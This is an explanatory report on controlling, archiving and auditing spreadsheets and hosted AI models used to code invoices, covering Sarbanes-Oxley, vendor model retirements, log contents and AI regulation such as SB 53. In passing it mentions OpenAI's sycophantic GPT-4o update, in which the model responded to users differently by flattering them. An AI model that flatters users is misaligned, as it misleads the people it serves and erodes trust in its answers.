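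A pinned model from a large vendor is probably the better choice for 4,000 invoices a month, as long as the manufacturer runs its own test every night and keeps the old formula as a check. Running the model in-house suits a company that already employs the engineers, or one that wants to retrain every week and can't find a vendor that still allows it.

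## Retiring a spreadsheet or a model

Retiring a version of a spreadsheet or model means stopping staff from using it while keeping it where the company can still open it. The company may need it years later, if a tax inspector questions its figures or the company finds a mistake in accounts it has already published.

### Putting a spreadsheet away

When the manufacturer's $7,500 formula takes effect on July 1, the controller moves the June file to a separate archive that staff can read but not change, and labels the file with the dates it was in use. The ledger system stops accepting imports from that file.

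*Beyond Regulatory Compliance for Spreadsheet Controls* (Leon, Abraham and Kalbers, 2010) makes the IT department responsible for archiving and back-up. This is sensible, because someone who has manipulated a spreadsheet shouldn't control the old copies that would prove it.

An archived file also has to work on its own. If it takes the list of equipment makers from another workbook, opening it next year may load next year's list. The controller should archive the linked workbooks too, along with a copy of the file with fixed values in place of formulas.

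The archive is most useful when something has gone wrong. Suppose nobody notices the mistyped $50,000 cutoff until the following August. An accountant opens the year's 12 archived monthly files and gets the same totals as the published accounts, which confirms these are the right files. The accountant then changes the cutoff back to $5,000 and finds the 130 misclassified purchases. Without the archive, the accountant would have to guess from the ledger entries which rule the company had applied.

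For the riskiest spreadsheets, a company may do better to move the calculation into an application that the IT department controls, as Fannie Mae's regulator wanted. The company would run both for a few months, explain any differences, and then archive the spreadsheet.

Getting people to give up the spreadsheet can be harder than building the application. Leon and colleagues cite surveys about "spreadmarts", spreadsheets in which staff collect and rework company data for themselves. About 80% of IT professionals wanted to eliminate them, but 60% to 80% of the analysts and managers affected thought they were a good solution. Executives' orders to get rid of them usually failed.

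### How long to keep the records

Federal rules require auditors to keep records for a fixed period but are much looser for the companies they audit. An SEC rule that followed from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires auditors to keep the papers from an audit for seven years. PCAOB standards require those papers to be detailed enough for an experienced auditor who had no part in the work to understand what the auditor did and concluded.

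The manufacturer must keep books and records that reflect its transactions accurately and in reasonable detail, along with evidence that supports management's assessment of its controls. Securities law sets no general retention period for either, but tax law adds its own periods, usually at least three years.

The company can't rely on the auditor's papers to fill gaps in its own records. An auditor who tested the June formula may have kept a copy of it, but has no reason to keep the other 11 monthly files. Seven years is a reasonable minimum retention period for the company too, because otherwise the auditor's papers will refer to files that no longer exist.

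After seven years the controller can approve deleting a file and its back-ups, and record what the company deleted. If an investigation has started or seems likely, the company has to stop deleting files. Section 802 of the Act made it a crime to destroy or falsify records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

### Archiving a model the company holds

A company that runs its own model can archive it in much the same way if it saves every configuration item, including the weights and serving software, along with that version's test results and approval.

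Storage isn't a serious obstacle. A model with 8 billion parameters takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Even if the manufacturer released a new version every week, seven years of versions would take about 5.8 terabytes, which fits on one large hard drive.

Running the archived model again in seven years is harder. The old serving software will have known security holes, so the company should run it on a machine with no network connection. The company may also no longer have the same type of chip, and in Suzuki's test, changing the chip altered 4.4% of the verdicts. If the same rate applied to invoices, rerunning one month's 4,000 would give different answers for about 175. The company therefore needs to keep the original answers as well as the model.

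### When a vendor withdraws its model

With a hosted model, the vendor keeps the weights, so the manufacturer can archive only its own prompts, data and records. Once the vendor withdraws the model, the manufacturer can't run it again.

Vendors give very different amounts of warning. In May 2026 Microsoft, which hosts other developers' models as well as its own, normally retired a model 18 months after release and refused all extensions. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle*, most models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since September 7, 2026 get six months' notice. Google gave two weeks' notice when it announced on December 1, 2026 that requests for Gemini 4 Argon would go to another model from December 15, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

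| Service | Notice | Time from release to withdrawal | What a later request gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models | 16 months for GPT-5 | An error |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 12 to 14 months for the Claude 4 models retired so far | An error |
| Microsoft Foundry | At least 60 days | Usually 18 months | On standard plans, an answer from the replacement, unless the customer has turned this off |
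| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Varies by model | An error, unless the customer has a private arrangement |
| Google's Gemini API | 2 weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | 9 weeks for Gemini 4 Argon | An answer from the replacement |

When a vendor retires a model, an error is inconvenient but safer for the accounts than an answer from a replacement. If the model stops, the manufacturer's clerks have to code about 180 invoices a day, which takes six hours at two minutes each. If the vendor substitutes another model, the ledger fills with entries from a replacement that nobody at the company has tested. On March 31, 2026, Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o and moved standard customers to GPT-5.1. Customers could choose to have the service stop instead, and a finance department should choose that option.

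Substitution also makes it easy to draw the wrong conclusion from a rerun. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13, 2026 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8. An auditor who repeated a September request in November, using the same model name, would get an answer from Gemini 3.8 Flash. An archived spreadsheet, by contrast, opens with its original formulas.

The same model can also stay available longer on one service than on another. On November 16, Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported on Google's service for businesses. The manufacturer has to check both the name of the model and the terms of the service it pays for.

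Once Amazon has scheduled a model for retirement, customers who don't use it for 15 days may lose access even before the withdrawal date. An accountant who keeps an old model only to rerun old invoices at the end of each quarter could therefore find it unavailable.

### How often the company would have to migrate

The manufacturer gets less use out of a model than the model's lifetime suggests, because it can't adopt the model on the day of release and has to test it first. If a model lasts L months, is already a months old when the company starts its trial, and the trial takes t months, the company can use it for

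U = L − a − t

months. Suppose the model lasts 14 months, like Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the company starts its two-month trial when the model is three months old. It then gets nine months of use and has to migrate four times in three years. With Microsoft's 18 months it would get 13 months. Only by starting the trial on release day could it get a full year from a 14-month model.

Gemini 3.7 Flash lasted eight weeks on Google's developer service. The manufacturer's two-month trial would have ended just as the model disappeared.

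A company with an annual audit should expect to migrate to a new model and revalidate about once a year, and sometimes twice. Because the model will change in nearly every financial year, the auditor will rarely be able to carry last year's test forward, and the company can't follow the three-year cycle that Toshkoff and Sacramone recommend for ordinary software. By the end of the seven-year retention period, the company may have records from seven to nine models, most of which it can no longer run.

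### What the log has to contain

After a hosted model is gone, the company has to explain its entries from the log. For each invoice, the log should include:

- the invoice exactly as the model received it, and the full text of any contract passages the system retrieved;
- the prompt, confidence cutoff and other settings in force at the time;
- the model name the company requested and the name the vendor returned, which may reveal a substitution;
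- the model's complete answer and confidence score, before other software turned them into a ledger entry;
- the time, the vendor's request number and the number of the ledger entry;
- whether the entry went straight to the ledger or to a clerk, and who changed it.

The company has to keep this log itself. A Google logging feature that became generally available in October 2026 records the model, the number of tokens and any error code for every request, but not the prompt or the answer. It could show that the manufacturer used a certain model on June 28, but not why a pump was booked to the equipment account.

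An auditor with a full log can often review an entry without the model. If the pump cost $6,200 and the prompt in force on June 28 set the minimum for equipment at $5,000, equipment was the right account, and the auditor needs only the invoice and the policy to confirm it. At 200 kilobytes per invoice, a year's records take about 10 gigabytes. They belong in read-only storage that neither the data team nor the finance manager can alter.

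The log doesn't show how the model would have handled invoices it never processed. In March, an auditor might want to know whether last year's model would have caught a certain kind of duplicate credit note. The auditor could test an archived spreadsheet by entering such a note, but can't run that test on a model that has been withdrawn.

Before the model becomes unavailable, the manufacturer could prepare for some of these questions by running the 3,000 test invoices one last time, along with a few hundred invented ones for unusual cases such as credit notes, leases and mixed bills. At $1 per million tokens, this would cost under $4. The results won't cover everything an auditor might ask later, but they would provide a sample of how the model behaved.

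### GPT-4o's return and Anthropic's preserved weights

Vendors sometimes bring back a retired model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. After protests from paying customers, it reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) explained that some customers had needed more time to move their work to another model.

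OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reported that by then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. Companies that call the model from their own software can use it until January 14, 2027.

A model can leave ChatGPT before it leaves OpenAI's service for developers, which matters if clerks paste invoices into a chat window. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, four months after its release. Developers can use it until April 2027.

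OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because many customers wanted it for daily use. A manufacturer that needs an old model for one week to answer an auditor doesn't have that influence. OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but that is unlikely to be worth the price for processing 4,000 invoices a month.

In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its released models. It acknowledges that retiring models has downsides for researchers and for users who value them, and may raise concerns about safety and the models' welfare. Anthropic hopes to make past models publicly available again but has set no date.

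Preserving a model's weights is currently of little use to an outside auditor. It gives the auditor no right to run the model and no way to check that the stored weights are the ones that coded the manufacturer's invoices. The auditor would also need the old serving software and a way to send requests in the old format. Even if Anthropic provided all of this, the model might not repeat its old answers, since hosted models can give different answers to the same request.

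In a large fraud case, a court or regulator could persuade or order the vendor to run the old model, but only if the vendor has kept the weights. An ordinary audit has to depend on the log.

### Copies and descendants

Retiring the official version doesn't remove everything that came from it. Someone in another department may have copied the invoice spreadsheet and built a budget on it. If the company retires the original because its formula was wrong, the budget is still wrong. But the company can search its drives for workbooks that contain the same formula.

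A model can have descendants too. Suppose the purchasing team trains the manufacturer's fine-tuned invoice model further to sort contracts. The finance department later discovers that somebody deliberately miscoded the training invoices, and retires its version. The purchasing team's version may have the same fault, but searching for the fingerprint of the original weights would miss it, because the search finds only exact copies and further training changes the fingerprint. The inventory should therefore record which model each new one came from, so that when the company retires a model for a fault, it can retest all its descendants.

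A vendor that hosts fine-tuned models decides how long they last. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o hosted by OpenAI will stop working when the base model does, in January 2027. Microsoft lists October 1, 2027 as the retirement date for fine-tuned versions of one GPT-4o release on its service. If Microsoft still accepts it as a customer for that model, a manufacturer that wants the extra months would have to retrain its model on Microsoft's service and then validate the result.

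Nobody can shut down an open-weight model in this way. Its developer can take down the download page and publish a warning, but anyone who has already downloaded the weights can keep running them, train them further and pass them on. This makes it easier for the manufacturer to archive the model, but no vendor will switch off a faulty version, so someone at the company has to read the developer's warnings and find every copy.

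## Who checks that the controls are kept, and what they have found

A finance department can write good rules for its spreadsheets and models and then ignore them, or follow them and still miss an error. Management is supposed to find out whether either is happening before it signs the annual report. There is some evidence of what companies find when they check their spreadsheets, but almost none for AI models.

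### A survey of 38 companies

Coster and colleagues give the most detailed account of spreadsheet controls under Section 404. Their 2011 paper covers 38 US public companies, and a journal version, *A spreadsheet life cycle analysis and the impact of Sarbanes–Oxley* (2012), covers 43. To find people who knew about the controls, they posted links in LinkedIn groups for auditors and wrote to personal contacts. They also telephoned companies from a list of the 200 largest in Southern California and from a random sample of the S&P 1500 stock index.

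In the 2011 version, most companies lacked written rules for the basic steps of a change:

| Written procedure or policy | Companies without it |
|---|---|
| To prevent unwanted changes | 61% |
| To request a change | 71% |
| To test whether a change is accurate | 61% |
| To track changes | 74% |
| To keep staff on the latest version | 61% |
| On who is qualified to change a spreadsheet | 87% |
| On spreadsheets in general | 88% |

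Companies did better on storage. About 77% kept files in restricted folders, and 87% regularly backed up critical spreadsheets. An IT department can set up both without asking accountants to work differently, but change control takes a colleague's time whenever someone edits a formula.

The percentages in the table come from only 24 to 31 companies, because the sample was small and respondents could skip questions. The response rate cannot be calculated. About three quarters of the companies had more than $1 billion in assets, and smaller companies may do worse because they have fewer accountants to check each other's work. However, staff at a company without a written procedure may still ask colleagues to check every change.

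Internal reviews had found lapses in following the spreadsheet rules at 11 of 24 companies, and spreadsheet-related errors in the financial statements at 5 of the 24. Even if these companies were a random sample, the true share with such errors could be from about 7% to 42%. Coster and colleagues don't report whether the errors were material. They also don't report whether the five companies had weaker controls than the others, so the survey can't show whether the controls work.

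### Skipped checks and checks that miss

When people say that a spreadsheet control failed, they often mean that nobody used it. That happened at Fannie Mae, which needed a lock that stopped unapproved changes from being used. JPMorgan did approve its faulty risk model, so it needed a better review.

The PCAOB's definition of a control deficiency, which Leon and colleagues quote, covers both the design of a control and its operation. The design is deficient if the manufacturer has no rule about reviewing formula changes, and the operation is deficient if the rule exists but the reviewer signs without looking at the change.

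Most of the evidence about spreadsheets concerns controls that companies didn't have or didn't use. Only 16% of the finance professionals in the 2005 Deloitte webcast said their firms tested nearly all of their materially important spreadsheets. Panko and Ordway add that most of those who claimed to test probably meant looking the file over, not checking it cell by cell. Few companies were applying PwC's controls fully, so the poor record of spreadsheets is weak evidence against those controls.

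### How much a careful reviewer catches

Even careful reviewers miss many errors. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarizes nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, who found 60% of the errors on average. In 14 laboratory studies, people building spreadsheets made errors in 3.9% of cells.

If a finance department changes 100 formulas a year and gets about 4% of them wrong, a single reviewer who catches 60% of errors would miss one or two of the four. A second, independent reviewer would raise the share caught to 84% if every error were equally easy to spot. But some errors are much harder to spot than others. In one experiment with 14 errors, three were each found by fewer than 10% of the experienced developers who took part. Two reviewers together would catch an error like that less than 19% of the time.

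Omissions are especially hard to find because there is no wrong cell to look at. For example, the manufacturer's formula has no rule for credit notes, and a reviewer could easily check everything in the formula without noticing that the rule is missing.

The number of errors to find is also uncertain. Panko and Ordway's figure was 5.2% of formulas, but *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009) cites a later study of 50 working spreadsheets that found errors in 1.79% of 270,722 formulas. At the lower rate, a chain of 20 formulas has about a 30% chance of containing an error, compared with 66% at the higher rate.

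Panko recommends inspection by teams, as in software development, where a single inspector finds only 20% to 40% of the errors. The controls proposed for the AI invoice model carry a similar risk, because they depend on an accountant who reads invoices and writes an answer key. A second person should check at least the equipment invoices in that key, since a wrong answer there would count against every correct version of the model.

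### What companies have disclosed

Public companies rarely disclose material weaknesses in their spreadsheet controls. Leon and colleagues searched a database of more than 20,000 public companies and found that 77 had disclosed such weaknesses between 2004 and the first half of 2008, in a total of 113 annual reports. Those 77 are under 0.4% of the companies in the database, although many companies in it did not yet have to report on their controls.

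This is hard to reconcile with a survey in which 88% of companies had no spreadsheet policy. Other controls may have made up for some of the missing ones, but some managers and auditors probably didn't examine spreadsheets very closely.

More recent counts don't separate spreadsheets from other technology. KPMG's *Trends in material weaknesses* (2026) found that 238 companies, about 7% of those filing annual reports, disclosed a material weakness in the year to June 2025. Problems with IT, software, security or access contributed in 58% of cases, up from 31% in 2021. KPMG attributes the rise partly to the growing number of IT systems companies must assess. Deloitte gives a similar figure, 61%, and singles out failures in access and change management.

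One disclosure that KPMG quotes shows how such a failure spreads to other controls. A company had deficient controls over the tools that imported and converted data from outside processors. It therefore had to treat every automated control that used the data, and the manual controls that relied on it, as ineffective. Deficient controls over the manufacturer's invoice model would have the same effect if other controls used the model's output.

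In early 2026 the technology company Kyndryl reported material weaknesses after reviewing how it managed its cash, but CFO Dive noted that the company had not restated any results.

### Whether better controls mean fewer errors

In *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023. Management cited ineffective controls in 93 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a company that has just corrected its accounts would struggle to justify calling its controls effective.

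Warnings issued before a restatement are more informative. GAO cites a 2023 study of companies that restated their accounts. Auditors had given 34% of them an adverse opinion on their controls during the misstated period or the year before. The auditors had given the other 66% a favorable opinion, which they revised only after the problem became public.

Comparing companies with and without an auditor's attestation doesn't show how well the attestation prevents errors either. From 2014 to 2016, an average of 2.7% of mid-sized companies that needed the attestation made a material restatement each year, compared with 2.5% of smaller, exempt companies. The rate was 4.0% among newly listed exempt companies and 1.5% among the largest companies. These groups differ in size, age and complexity, so the attestation could be preventing many errors or very few.

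The better evidence on spreadsheets comes from experiments. Leon and colleagues cite a study in which several developers built the same spreadsheet separately, and comparing their results made the final version more accurate. That supports recomputing the answer independently, as the reviewer of the $7,500 formula did. Nobody appears to have measured errors at a company before and after it introduced change control.

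### What makes a company comply

Section 302 of the Act makes the chief executive and chief financial officer take personal responsibility for the controls every quarter. Under Section 906, an executive who willfully certifies a report knowing that it breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison. That risk gives a chief financial officer good reason to ask who can edit the invoice spreadsheet.

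At larger companies the auditor also gives an opinion on the controls, and the PCAOB inspects the auditor's work and can discipline the firm. PCAOB staff found that auditors lacked enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% of those inspected in 2024. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

Public disclosure adds pressure from investors. Leon and colleagues cite research showing that the stock market reacts badly when management discloses a weakness. But that pressure works slowly. Of the 740 companies that disclosed a material weakness between 2021 and 2025, KPMG found that 269 did so in more than one year and nine in all five.

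### California's SB 53 and the European code

For updates made by AI developers, the closest legal counterpart in the United States is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage.

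A developer has to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the report includes the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million according to the law firm ZwillGen, also have to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

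SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified", so the developer is the first to judge whether an update needs a report. OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o, which came before the law, would have been hard to classify because the model kept its name and most of its abilities but responded to users quite differently.

Large developers also have to publish and follow a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. If they change it, they have 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the law doesn't specify the standards or methods in the framework. Section 404, by contrast, requires management to use a recognized framework that somebody else wrote.

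| | Section 404 | SB 53, for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers for the controls | The chief executive and chief financial officer, personally | The company |
| What the controls must meet | A recognized framework, usually COSO's | The developer's own published framework |
| Who tests them from outside | The auditor, at larger companies | Nobody has to |
| Who oversees the tester | The PCAOB | Nobody |
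| What the public learns | Material weaknesses, at least once a year | A report on each new or substantially modified model |

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but SB 53 left them out. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems likely, because an official who sees only what the developer publishes would have trouble noticing that its staff had skipped a test.

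Defenders of California's SB 53 see it as a way to gather evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) calls the law a critical first step and says California should strengthen the organizations that evaluate models and ensure that developers report enough about serious incidents. Other states have followed. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53 (Gluck, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois had also enacted a law by October 2026, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

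The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals with updates more directly. Developers who sign it agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a safety report on each of their models that poses systemic risk. They also agree to revise the report if something materially undermines their reasons for considering the model safe, as further training or access to new tools could. They generally have to update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months. This deadline is useful because it applies even if the developer doesn't consider any change to the model important.

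The manufacturer would learn little about its invoices from any of this. A vendor could comply with SB 53 and the European code and still release an update that miscodes 25 equipment purchases a month, because those errors would not count as a catastrophic risk.

### When developers retest their own models

AI developers' own frameworks have used several triggers for retesting models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) of the last one assessed, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since replaced those versions.

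Anthropic's rule dealt with the problem of many small updates. If each update raises effective compute by 35%, none comes close to a fourfold increase over the previous version. But five together multiply effective compute by about 4.5, so the fifth would trigger an assessment. If the updates were smaller still, the six-month limit would trigger one.

OpenAI's framework of April 2025 relies more on judgment. It covers significant changes in how the company deploys a model, and incremental updates that bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI can't identify such a gain until it has run some tests, so the second condition works only if the company routinely tests small updates too.

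These triggers are all mainly meant to catch models that have become more capable. They would probably miss an update that made a model flatter its users, or a routing fault like Anthropic's in 2025. A finance department needs to retest after any change, because a model can become worse at the department's accounts without becoming more dangerous.

### Proposals for outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system much closer to Section 404. Independent auditors would get access to a developer's confidential information, check its claims about safety and security, and judge its practices against outside standards. A nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could revoke their accreditation.

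Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The lowest, which corresponds to the best current practice, relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for leading developers, and say the top two aren't yet feasible.

The proposal, which resembles audit benchmarking, handles updates better than an annual audit would. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when those conditions no longer apply. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, review major releases and serious incidents as they occur, and use software to monitor the models' settings and behavior for changes.

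It would also share a weakness of financial auditing if the audited company chose and paid its auditor. Brundage and colleagues want rules against shopping for a favorable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and research into other ways of paying auditors.

California may provide some of this checking. In 2026 it adopted what the governor's office calls the nation's first standards for independent AI audits, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. On December 7, legislators introduced the ASSURE Act, or AB 1. *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) reports that the bill would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix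 some technical problems. A more aggressive bill introduced the same day, SB 27, would make developers wait before using a new model in their own AI research.

### What finance departments have in place

No academic or official survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to show how many companies keep an inventory of the AI systems they use in their accounts, or how many have a procedure for changing those systems.

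The nearest evidence is about adoption. KPMG's *Revolutionizing internal controls* (2026) reports a poll of about 3,900 audit and risk leaders, taken during a webcast in April. About 55% said their finance and accounting functions were just starting with AI and related technology or running pilots, 26% reported moderate progress and 5% a high level of progress. Attendees of a KPMG webcast on the subject are probably more interested in it than most. The published results cover obstacles such as lack of time and money, but not inventories or change controls.

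Controls over AI are probably not much better than the spreadsheet controls that Coster and colleagues found nine years after Congress passed the Act. Prompts and thresholds are as easy to edit as formulas, and many of the same people edit them. Researchers could check this fairly easily by asking companies the same four questions about preventing, requesting, testing and tracking changes, once for prompts and settings and once for models.

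Auditors may start to find the gaps anyway. KPMG's specialists expect outside auditors to analyze whole sets of transactions instead of samples. An auditor who recoded all 48,000 of the manufacturer's invoices with a different model could find a pattern of miscoded equipment that a monthly sample of 60 would often miss.

### What the checking costs, and who pays

Besides paying for the auditor's attestation under Section 404, companies pay their own staff and consultants to document and test controls. A 2023 Protiviti survey, which GAO cites, found that these internal costs averaged $1 million to $1.3 million a year for companies with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion. Companies with a single location averaged about $700,000.

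Some companies pay far more for the attestation than GAO's median increase of $219,000. The chief executive of Arcutis, which develops treatments for skin diseases, told a House hearing that the company had spent $11 million on Section 404(b), according to Thomson Reuters' *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*. A member of another company's audit committee told GAO that the company's auditors spent 8,000 hours testing controls in 2024, up from 3,000 in 2012. The member blamed the PCAOB's changing requirements, but PCAOB officials said the standard hadn't changed since 2007.

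Compliance costs small companies the most relative to their assets, because much of the work is the same whatever the company's size. Cunningham (2025), a professor at the University of Delaware, told Congress that companies, and ultimately their employees and active investors, pay for controls that passive investors rely on, though passive investors also pay because they own shares. Cunningham argues more convincingly that "compliance is not the same as accuracy", since a company with good controls can still misreport its results.

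The controls over the manufacturer's invoice model would cost little by comparison. Each year an accountant would spend about 120 hours reading changed invoices, 120 hours renewing the test set and 173 hours checking the weekly samples. At $75 an hour, this work would cost about $31,000, and the nightly test would add $1,100. These figures leave out the engineers' time and the yearly move to a new model. For ten such models, the accountant's work alone would cost more than the median increase in audit fees.

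Vendors impose some of these costs on their customers. When OpenAI withdraws a model, every company that used it for accounting has to test the replacement on its own transactions, at its own expense. A vendor that kept each model available for an extra year would spare thousands of finance departments a round of testing, but it has little reason to consider their savings when it sets the retirement date.
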